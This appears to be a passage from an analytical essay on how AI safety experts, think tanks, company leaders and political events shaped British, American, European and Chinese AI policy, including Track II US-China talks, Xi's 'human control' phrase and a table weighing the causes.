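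On 15 August 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer appointed Leung as his AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She divided her time between 10 Downing Street and the institute. Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025) reported that she replaced Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons. By then Labour had replaced Sunak's Conservatives, so her position no longer depended on the politicians who had first wanted the Taskforce. Her job had also become broader, because Starmer wanted help using AI for economic growth as well as preparing for its dangers.

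The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute now employs about 100 people from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and has received £360 million in public money. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

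Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the technology department in his first week. He put the AI Security Institute under a new unit at the centre of government, according to Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026). Jade Leung gave up her two full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to a newer AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

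Burnham has since warned, after conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks.

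## Which Chinese experts shaped China's international engagement in 2023?

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, represented China at Bletchley Park. By then, several Chinese scientists and a retired diplomat had been discussing AI's dangers with foreigners for years. In 2023 they signed warnings alongside Western researchers, and one of them addressed the UN Security Council.

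The influence of Chinese experts is harder to trace than that of specialists in Washington or London, because Chinese ministries seldom reveal who drafted a policy or whose advice they took. The best evidence of it is that President Xi Jinping used a phrase in 2023 about keeping AI under human control that an expert committee had used in 2021. But China's leaders also wanted a say in any international rules, and that alone could explain why they sent Wu.

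### Scientists, advisers and a diplomat

The table draws on two Carnegie Endowment publications, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) and *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024).

| Person | Position | Work on AI risk before ChatGPT | Connection to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Sits on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance |
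| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance | Chaired that committee when it published ethical norms for AI in 2021 | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Led work on another set of AI principles in 2019 | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs |
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize | Raised AI safety in public talks from about 2020 | Xi later praised his scientific work in a public letter |
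| Gao Wen | Dean at Peking University and director of a large AI laboratory | Co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risk | Led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership |

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory, published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with universities and technology companies. Zeng directed BAAI's research on AI ethics and safety. Most of the principles were general, such as doing good and being responsible, but others encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence and warned against a malicious race to build AI.

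In a blunter paper, Gao and his co-authors argued that a system able to improve itself could far surpass human abilities, and that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Western researchers had made similar arguments for years. Sheehan points out that the paper mattered because Gao sat on high-level advisory bodies and had taught the Politburo about AI.

Two others had less formal connections to the state. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, was founding dean of another Tsinghua institute, which works on AI for industry. Brian Tse, a former GovAI affiliate, founded Concordia AI in Beijing in 2020 to bring Chinese and foreign safety researchers together. Concordia most resembled the small Western nonprofits described earlier, but Tse had less access than someone like Xue.

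Senior Chinese academics can reach officials without a fellowship. Sheehan writes that academics tend to fill government advisory committees in China, while business leaders are less eager or able to shape public debate than American executives are. His research, as described in AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, suggests that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow debates abroad and bring those ideas into the drafting of regulations. A scientist who signed a statement in Oxford could therefore reach officials in Beijing even if nobody had asked for his advice.

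### How unofficial talks reach officials

Track II talks are unofficial talks between scholars and former officials. The longest-running Track II talks on AI between the United States and China began in Beijing in October 2019. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of the Brookings Institution, led the two teams. The teams met again in Munich in February 2020 and by video that October, according to *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, paid for the talks.

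The circle was small, with just over 20 people taking part in the fifth round of the dialogue in October 2021, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V* (2021). They focused mainly on AI in weapons and national security rather than the frontier models that alarmed politicians in 2023.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the talks, explained how they are supposed to work. Participants look for ideas on which the two governments' policies might overlap. Because no participant speaks for a government, both governments have "total deniability" and can adopt an idea or ignore it. Officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study, so they rely on outsiders for that work. Edelman said a Track II group might have better ideas than official negotiators,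 but he did not claim that it has better access.

The teams' glossary is an example of the work he meant. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed its first six terms, including "autonomy" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, and did not try to agree on shared ones. Officials who later negotiated about autonomous weapons could then check whether they were using the terms in the same way.

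Fu and several of the Americans had held senior government posts, and such people can also carry ideas into government. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy until 2023, later led the American team, as he told an audience at Brookings (2025).

Brookings counts agreement on human control of nuclear weapons among the dialogue's main contributions. By April 2024 the teams had agreed that people, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use such weapons. That November Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle when they met in Peru. The scholars may have influenced that statement, but the idea could as easily have come into the dialogue from the American government. The Pentagon had already adopted the principle for American weapons in 2022, while Kahl was its head of policy.

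It is also unclear how much the talks contributed to the official dialogue on AI that Biden and Xi endorsed on 15 November 2023. A commentary in China-US Focus says that unofficial talks laid "an important foundation" for it. Yet after more than four years of unofficial talks, the two sides came to the first official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, with different expectations about the agenda. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings talks, called the meeting "shambolic".

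### The experts' year

The table lists separately who took part in the events of 2023, what they advised, and any sign that Chinese policy changed as a result.

| Event in 2023 | Chinese participants | Advice they gave | Sign of an effect on Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May, statement on extinction | Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and others signed | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority | None known |
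| June, BAAI's annual conference | Leading Chinese scientists, with Western colleagues | Public discussion of frontier AI safety for a full day | None direct, though a government-backed laboratory was the host |
| 18 July, UN Security Council | Zeng briefed the Council | Give the UN a central role | Matched what China already wanted |
| October, scientists' meeting at Ditchley Park | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and two other Chinese scientists | Register and audit advanced AI | None known that year |
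| 18 October, Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi announced it | Human control of AI, from the 2021 norms | A phrase in the text |
| 26 October, UN advisory body on AI | The UN appointed Zeng and the law professor Zhang Linghan | Advice to the UN, in a personal capacity | None known that year |
| 1–2 November, Bletchley summit | Wu for the government, with people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI | Not public | China signed the declaration |

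Zeng spoke at the Security Council as an expert, as did Jack Clark of Anthropic, and not as a representative of the Chinese government. Britain held the Council's presidency that month and planned the session as one of its main events, according to a preview by Security Council Report (2023). China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, presented his government's position separately as five principles for governing AI, China Daily (2023) reported.

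Zeng told the Council that the UN "must play a central role" in setting up a framework for AI. The text of his speech, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (Zeng, 2023), appeared the next day in *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. China has long preferred to deal with such questions at the UN, where it has a Security Council veto and many friendly governments. Zeng may have influenced officials, followed them or simply agreed with them. He also warned that advanced AI might lead to human extinction, a much stronger statement than Chinese diplomats usually make.

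Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further and convened the meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, organised it with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The scientists wanted an international regulator, compulsory registration and audits of advanced systems, and ways to shut such systems down immediately. They also wanted developers to spend about a third of their research budgets on safety.

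They published these demands on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). Xi had announced his initiative 13 days earlier, so the statement can't have prompted it. Delegates could still have seen the statement before the summit, but the declaration they signed there contained nothing as specific.

The scientists' contacts with one another may have mattered more than the statement. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper from the same month, had 24 authors, including Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. Its other authors included David Krueger, who was helping Britain's taskforce prepare for the summit, and Gillian Hadfield, who had worked on the July paper about frontier regulation. By late 2023, leading Chinese experts thus belonged to the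 same network as people advising the British government.

### Where Xi's phrase came from

In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue, published six ethical norms for AI. One was that people should ensure AI is always under human control. Xi asked for the same thing in the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese clause is identical in both documents, though their English translations differ by a word or two.

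Sheehan calls this an echo of the committee's language. He notes that the norms had come from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the party leadership's views, whereas Xi's use of the phrase made it a principle the leadership endorsed. Since the committee wrote the clause more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the drafters of the initiative could take it from an existing Chinese document instead of borrowing from a foreign one.

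But the phrase is weaker evidence than it seems, because party leaders had been saying for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks their main concerns then were national security and China's control over the technology. Xue's committee may have taken the leaders' slogan and given it a meaning closer to the one foreign safety researchers use. If so, the party leaders and the committee could have influenced each other.

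Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. An official who promises *anquan* may be thinking of a model that escapes human control, a hacked computer or a politically unacceptable answer from a chatbot. The clause about human control is useful partly because it is less ambiguous.

Safety researchers had less influence on the rest of the initiative. There, the government supported UN discussions about an international institution for AI and defended every country's right to develop the technology. It also objected to technological monopolies, exclusive groups of countries and "unilateral coercive measures". Xi announced the initiative one day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, so diplomats and economic officials had an obvious interest in these objections.

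### The ministries behind the decisions

Several ministries shared responsibility for AI, and they sometimes competed for it. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, had led work on binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. The science ministry had published the ethical norms and sent Wu to Bletchley. The foreign ministry represented China at the UN. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had its own research institutes working on AI standards and tests.

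The Cyberspace Administration and the foreign ministry published the text of Xi's initiative, but neither named its drafters. The government also did not say who decided to accept Britain's invitation. A vice-minister is unlikely to have signed an international declaration without approval from above his ministry, so senior leaders and the diplomats who advised them probably made the final decision. Xue's committee was attached to the science ministry, which gave him access to Wu but no authority over anyone else.

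### Did the experts move Beijing, or did status?

The case that these experts influenced China's engagement rests on their standing and on timing. Chinese officials already consulted Yao, Gao and Xue, who had raised AI risk before ChatGPT. Sheehan observes that official statements became clearer once many of China's leading scientists were warning about extreme risks. That is consistent with officials listening to the scientists, though ChatGPT might have alarmed both groups separately.

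However, China had good reasons to go to Bletchley even if its leaders thought the danger was remote. Officials had often worried that other countries would exclude China from making international rules, and the declaration placed no new duties on its signatories. Sheehan says that signing was a way for China to keep a role in making those rules, and that in late 2023 it was still unclear whether its leaders were genuinely concerned.

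Domestic policy supports the sceptical view. The government's final rules on generative AI, completed in July 2023, were less restrictive than the draft, as Singer and colleagues explain. They gave equal weight to development and safety, at a time when leaders wanted economic growth after the COVID lockdowns. Developers had to evaluate the safety of their products, but mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of them. If Yao had convinced the leadership that AI might destroy humanity, they would surely have wanted tests for that danger too.

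Nobody outside the leadership can be certain what it believed. When the China Media Project asked an analyst how well top leaders understand AI, the analyst said "we don't really know" and suggested looking at whom they listen to, such as Yao.

Status and diplomacy therefore seem the better explanation for China's presence at Bletchley. The experts had more effect on how China took part. Because Zeng, Yao and Xue had studied the subject and knew the foreign scientists, China could discuss frontier AI knowledgeably. The two explanations also partly depend on each other. Leaders who want influence abroad need experts whom foreigners respect, and experts with an unfashionable concern can get a hearing at home by showing that it brings the country influence.

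### China's AI safety association

The experts had more success in the years after the summit. In July 2024, party leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in their economic and social plan for the next five years. They put this passage near others on natural disasters and biosecurity, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section, which suggests they were thinking of large public dangers. But an official commentary mentioned jobs and privacy, and did not mention loss of control.

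By then Britain and the United States had safety institutes, and several Chinese groups wanted to run an equivalent. Institutes appeared in both Beijing and Shanghai, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". The government avoided choosing among them. In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, the China AI Safety and Development Association launched as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI and a research group under the industry ministry. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates the association's founding to June 2025, but Singer and colleagues had already described the Paris launch in detail by the middle of that month.

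Fu presented the association as China's version of an AI safety institute and said it had government support. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. In June 2025 it appeared to have no budget or staff of its own, while the British institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 people. Its main purpose was to represent China abroad. The association did not test models itself, though some of its members did.

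Singer and colleagues conclude that Beijing probably supported the association chiefly to take part in international discussions, although they also regard it as a victory for the experts. The association's documents suggest how its members balanced Chinese and foreign audiences. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. The English version of a proposal it presented in Paris calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version asks only for early warnings about such systems, without thresholds that would commit someone to deciding how much danger is too much.

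There were signs of wider influence before and after the launch. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by an industry group under the industry ministry's guidance. The commitments resembled those a mostly Western group of companies had made at the Seoul summit that May, so Chinese companies had adapted an idea from the international discussion. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed technical monitoring and emergency responses.

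### Official talks in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI. By then, the Tsinghua and Brookings teams had held 14 rounds of talks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Hass hoped officials would do the preparation they had neglected in 2024.

Economic officials took charge of the AI talks between China and the US. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI in September during trade consultations. Later that month, in Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and other news reports noted that China's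 foreign ministry called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House replaced "AI" with "super intelligence".

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. The scholars who spent years comparing definitions of "autonomy" could help define an incident, but only the governments can decide who would answer.

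Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should never take major military action autonomously. Bessent works on the channel with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xi's reported words were more general. He asked both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xue's committee had used the same phrase five years earlier.

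## How much do people already in place explain, compared with other causes?

In Washington and London, as in Beijing, specialists were only one of several possible causes of what governments did in 2023. ChatGPT had alarmed the public, the heads of AI companies had met Biden's team and Sunak, and some politicians wanted to lead the world on AI. Officials had also started some of the work before any of this.

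These causes are hard to separate within one country because so many of them arrived within a few months of each other. Comparing governments helps, because some were alarmed but lacked specialists, while others had specialists but passed no law.

### Two theories of policy change

The American political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. In a book first published in 1984, he described three largely independent "streams": people notice problems, specialists work on proposals (often for years, with little attention), and politics changes with elections and the public mood. Policy changes when someone joins the three during a brief opening, which Kingdon called a window. He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who wait for a window with a proposal ready.

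*Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) retells one of his examples, from the early 1970s. Policymakers in Washington kept worrying about the cost of public health insurance, and the head of a policy group had come across the idea of private, competing health insurers. When a policy window opened, that idea became the basis for health maintenance organisations.

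Peter Haas, another political scientist, gave experts a larger role. In 1992 he wrote about "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. He argued that when officials face a technical problem they don't understand, they turn to such people, who can then change what a government thinks its interests are. In earlier work on Mediterranean pollution, he found that governments supported the clean-up more strongly where marine scientists and ecologists had gained influence in the administration.

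If Kingdon is right, the policy window should explain why governments acted in 2023, and their measures should have been developed before it opened. If Haas is right, governments with well-connected experts should behave differently from those without, and governments that listen to the same experts should adopt similar policies. Both theories allow specialists to influence the content of policy, so choosing between them depends on whether specialists also changed what governments wanted.

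Haas's theory also requires experts to agree on a good deal. Deborah Raji and Jeff Alstott were both recognised experts in 2023, but they disagreed about which dangers deserved attention, so an official who wanted to follow expert advice had to choose which experts to follow.

### ChatGPT and the open letters

By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that its popularity surprised European legislators. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, say that ChatGPT galvanised concerns that Britain's approach might be insufficient. Their emphasis on ChatGPT is more believable because all three wrote for GovAI, and so had some reason to credit organisations like their own with the change.

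But ChatGPT did not change British policy immediately. Ministers still treated existential risk as remote in their white paper, published four months after ChatGPT's release and two weeks after GPT-4's.

The open letters fit the timing of the summit better. When Sunak announced it in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic" after the extinction statement, according to ITPro Today. The letters had less effect on his view of regulation. The day after the statement, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government as "keenly light touch", and it remained so. No government imposed the six-month pause demanded in the first letter.

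The Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter, had published another in 2015, in which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others called for research on making AI safe and beneficial. No prime minister called a summit in response. The more dramatic demand in the 2023 letter may explain some of the difference, but by then politicians could also try the technology themselves.

### Company leaders' access

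On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and President Biden joined briefly. Eleven weeks later, their companies and three others made the voluntary commitments. Company leaders must have influenced the wording, because the commitments needed their agreement. It is less clear that they persuaded Biden to act, since his administration had invited them to the meeting.

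Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May, and posted about it online, as Dazed (2023) reported. The official account, copied in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, says they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The extinction statement, which all three executives signed, came out six days later. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives also argued for a summit led by Britain. Sunak announced a summit two weeks after the meeting.

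That is stronger than the evidence that any think tank played a part in the decision to hold a summit, but it isn't proof, because Sunak may already have been considering one.

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) dates the companies' warnings earlier. Henry de Zoete, who had campaigned for Brexit and worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, became an adviser in Downing Street in 2022. He told Simon Case, Britain's most senior civil servant, that people from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. De Zoete arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing voice deepfake.

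Most of Dunn's interviewees were anonymous, and people who attended a meeting tend to remember it as important. But if the account is right, the companies reached Downing Street before either open letter was published. De Zoete was also already in place, but he got his position through politics and business and had not done an AI fellowship.

The companies did not all want the same thing. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the government's focus on safety was putting people off AI. Access alone can't explain why Sunak found Altman and Amodei more persuasive than Clegg. Sunak's own interests may explain it, or the specialists making similar arguments.

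### Political ambition and unfinished work

The Institute for Government, a London think tank, called Sunak's attempt to lead the global response to AI bold and risky. He had few other options. Washington had turned down British overtures about a joint technology council, according to Hayward, and Britain risked being squeezed between American and European rules. Britain also had no leading language model of its own, but it could host a summit without one, and the summit would put Sunak at the centre of events for two days.

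The idea of a British AI summit was five years old by 2023. In April 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. The committee thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Nobody has shown that Sunak or his advisers remembered the proposal, but if they did, they attached an existing solution to a new problem, much as Kingdon would expect.

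Boris Johnson had also talked about extreme risks as prime minister. In 2019 he asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". The speech led to no immediate policy. Johnson had the interest and the platform, but there was no public alarm and he had little reason to think the danger was close.

Policy work already under way helped the US response but worked against new rules for frontier models in Britain. Biden's staff could build on the NIST risk framework and earlier guidance on DNA screening. British officials had been planning since 2021 to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

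### Think tanks founded in 2023

Several new groups appeared in Washington in 2023. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes three. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which commissions opinion polls, launched in August with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began publishing in late September with support from Rethink Priorities, which Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million in 2022 for AI governance research. Americans for Responsible Innovation was still recruiting in October, and its co-founder Eric Gastfriend was funding it himself.

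They came too late to affect the year's main decisions. By August the companies had made their commitments, Sunak had announced his summit, and Zients's office had been working on AI for at least two months. The polling group said it had met two dozen lawmakers, so it may have influenced opinion in Congress.

Judging by the new groups, donors could have built substitutes for the older organisations fairly quickly, but they would have lacked experience. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruist student group at Harvard, and Daniel Colson, who led the polling group, had once helped run a project to start such groups at every college. Both already belonged to the movement, but that had not given them years of experience in AI policy. A new institute could commission a poll within weeks, but it could hardly have produced the Blueprint or the July paper that quickly.

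### How the causes fared in different governments

The European Union already had a bill. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate AI by its uses, such as screening job applicants. This left a gap for models that people could use for almost anything. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, lists the steps that followed:

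- August 2021. The Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation.
- November 2021. Slovenia, which chaired the member states' negotiations, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment.
- 2022. France took over the chair and developed the idea. Late in the year, member states agreed to put some duties on providers of general-purpose systems.
- June 2023. The European Parliament added a set of rules for foundation models.
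- December 2023. Negotiators settled on duties for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that posed systemic risks.

Uuk runs European policy at the Future of Life Institute and worked on these provisions, so he has an interest in showing that his organisation was right early. Still, governments had taken up the subject a year before ChatGPT. Gstrein and colleagues put more weight on the surprise of 2023, and call the Parliament's June text the first draft to take full account of the new systems. The two accounts are compatible, since specialists and diplomats had identified the problem before ChatGPT made it urgent.

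European negotiators also moved quickly, agreeing on rules for general-purpose models just over twelve months after ChatGPT's release, compared with eleven months for Biden's order. They did so despite objections from France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the final negotiation lasted 36 hours. The rules took much longer to apply, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, but they were binding law, which neither the US nor the UK achieved. The EU's existing bill seems to explain this better than any difference in expertise, because negotiators could add a chapter to it without starting again.

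Britain is the clearest case of a government that changed direction before it had hired many specialists, so in-house experts weren't necessary for the decision. Outside experts might have been, and the executives who met Rishi Sunak in May knew more about frontier models than anyone in Whitehall. Haas's theory of epistemic communities is compatible with this, although the experts he describes usually have less of a commercial stake in the subject.

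Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that the British government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. That is true of the summit and the new institute, but the government's position on legislation was about the same in December 2023 as it had been in March.

Congress had specialist fellows in several leading offices but passed no comprehensive AI law. The White House also had specialists, but the president could sign an order without winning a majority vote. The comparison suggests that a government's power to act matters more than the number of experts it has. But it is a weak test of what fellows could do, because most were junior and arrived after the senators had set their plans.

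Many of the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, such as Chile, Kenya and the Philippines, are not known to have had a network of AI policy specialists like those in Washington and London. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) explains that rulers' long-term plans drive AI policy in the Gulf states, with little of the open competition among interests that Kingdon observed in America. So a government did not need a network of specialists to sign. But signing required little of governments, and Britain, as host, had already chosen the subject. Specialists who influenced the British agenda could therefore affect what 28 countries signed without knowing anyone in most of them.

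Other international work on AI was under way without Sunak. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane places the summit among the first international initiatives on generative AI, alongside the G7's Hiroshima process and reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. G7 leaders agreed in May 2023 to start the Hiroshima process, before Sunak announced his summit. Governments would almost certainly have discussed the new models that year anyway, though perhaps with less attention to loss of control.

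### Weighing the causes

The table grades how strong the evidence is that each cause affected what governments did in 2023, not how large the effect was.

| Cause | Whether governments acted | How fast they acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks, fellowships and expert networks | Weak: Britain changed direction with one frontier researcher in the department | Moderate: researchers' contacts helped the Taskforce hire, but no dated drafts show time saved in Washington | Strong: Biden's order and the budget office's rules reuse their wording |
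| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Strong: governments with very different laws and experts all responded within a year | Moderate: the EU's slow work on general-purpose AI sped up afterwards | Weak: the same products led to different policies |
| Open letters | Moderate: the summit followed the second letter within days, but Sunak was already discussing existential threats | Weak: no official has said that a letter changed a deadline | Weak: no government adopted the pause |
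| Company leaders' access | Moderate: three executives argued for a British summit two weeks before Sunak announced it | Moderate: voluntary promises needed only their agreement | Strong for the voluntary commitments, weak for binding rules |
| Political ambition | Moderate: Sunak wanted a leading role and had few other ways to get one | Strong: Biden and Zients told staff to move faster than usual | Moderate: a summit suited a country without leading models |
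| Work already under way | Moderate: it committed the EU to a law, but Britain's plans favoured waiting | Strong: drafters could amend a bill or use existing powers | Strong: Biden's order cites earlier orders and guidance |
| Groups founded in 2023 | None: leaders had already decided | None: they were still setting up | Weak: they had met some lawmakers by October |

The answer depends heavily on who counts as already in place. The first row covers the think tanks, fellowships and expert networks that advised or staffed governments. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the letters, also existed before ChatGPT. Amodei, one of the executives who met Sunak, had commented on the 2018 research agenda by GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, so the two had long been in touch. If all of these people count, the evidence that people already in place helped governments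 decide to act rises from weak to moderate, because they did much of the public warning.

Even so, they had been giving warnings for years, and governments did little about frontier models before ChatGPT. The chip controls of October 2022 are an important exception, and closer to what Haas describes. But the argument for them fitted a worry about China that the president's security staff already had, while safety tests for language models didn't have the advantage of a similar existing worry.

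Without the specialists, governments would probably still have acted in 2023, but they might have chosen different policies. Britain's AI Council, for example, wanted a national language model. Biden's staff could have extended the Blueprint and the NIST framework without asking developers about biological weapons or models that evade human control. Companies were already testing for such dangers and might have supplied some of the expertise instead, but governments would then have relied even more on the firms they were trying to oversee.

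### What scholars have found

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known academic study of the AI safety community. It examines the community's web forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions. It concludes that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, which grows because its recruitment and research reinforce each other. Members in companies, universities and policy organisations keep the community's ideas in public debate.

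They use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas did, to mean a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Haas also required recognised expertise, and critics dispute that the AI safety community has it.

In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the team began its research in 2022 by looking at the Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to see who was working on AI safety. That was a sensible way to find a community few academics had studied. But researchers who start from an effective altruist donor will mostly find people connected to effective altruism, and may overestimate how much of AI safety the movement accounts for.

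The study is good evidence of how the community works, but it doesn't test how much the community changed government policy. Ahmed and colleagues say that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to the community for solutions, and they deliberately leave other groups for later research. Measuring the community's influence would require following its rivals through the same decisions. In the interview, Ahmed said that many sceptics on the fringes of the community became worried when ChatGPT came out. She also said the community was using institutions such as think tanks and polling organisations as they were designed to be used, and denied that it had distorted them.

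Later writers sometimes treat a small group's influence on policy as established. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the 2024 study, which it calls an ethnography, on the group's "outsized policy sway", but adds no new evidence about policy. It proposes a code of conduct that would make the group's claims easier for outsiders to check.

*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) reports a discussion among researchers who wanted to learn from the community's successes, which they thought included the national safety institutes and the summits. They credited the community's measurable tests and its practical proposals, which governments could add to existing rules. The American evidence fits the explanation based on practical proposals, since Biden adopted reporting duties that existing law allowed and did not adopt licensing. The explanation based on tests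 is harder to support because the researchers' example of good testing was the British institute's own work, which came too late to have persuaded the government to found the institute.

Other scholars study the stories people tell about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the visions of the future held by three groups, including people who warn of existential risk, and argues that such visions limit which policies governments consider. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues combined computer analysis of language with close reading to track how European policy documents and news articles discussed risk. Such research can help date a change in official language, but historians would still need drafts, emails or testimony to find out who caused it.

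### Biases in the evidence

Organisations that depend on donors have reason to claim credit, and most of what is known about their work comes from their own reports. Even in careful reports, they seldom say that a policy would have been the same without them.

Funding helps to explain why the organisations existed, but it doesn't show that they had influence, because ministers largely ignored them in 2021, when donors were already giving much of the money. Critics often infer influence from money all the same. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), published in spiked, declared that "The weirdos have captured Westminster" and argued that their subcultures would have languished without money from billionaires such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

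Failed proposals also leave fewer records than successful ones. Suppose a network makes 50 proposals and governments adopt five. A historian who starts from the five policies will find the network behind all five, but one who starts from the 50 proposals will see that 90% failed. Alstott's Senate testimony allows a small test that starts from the proposals. The White House adopted only one of his six recommendations in a form close to his.

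Nobody publishes a list of fellows who found no host, memos that officials ignored or secondments that achieved nothing. Some successes also go unreported, because congressional offices seldom discuss what their staff do and Chinese ministries rarely name their advisers. Published sources therefore probably overstate how often specialists succeeded, but they may also omit some of the cases where specialists mattered most.
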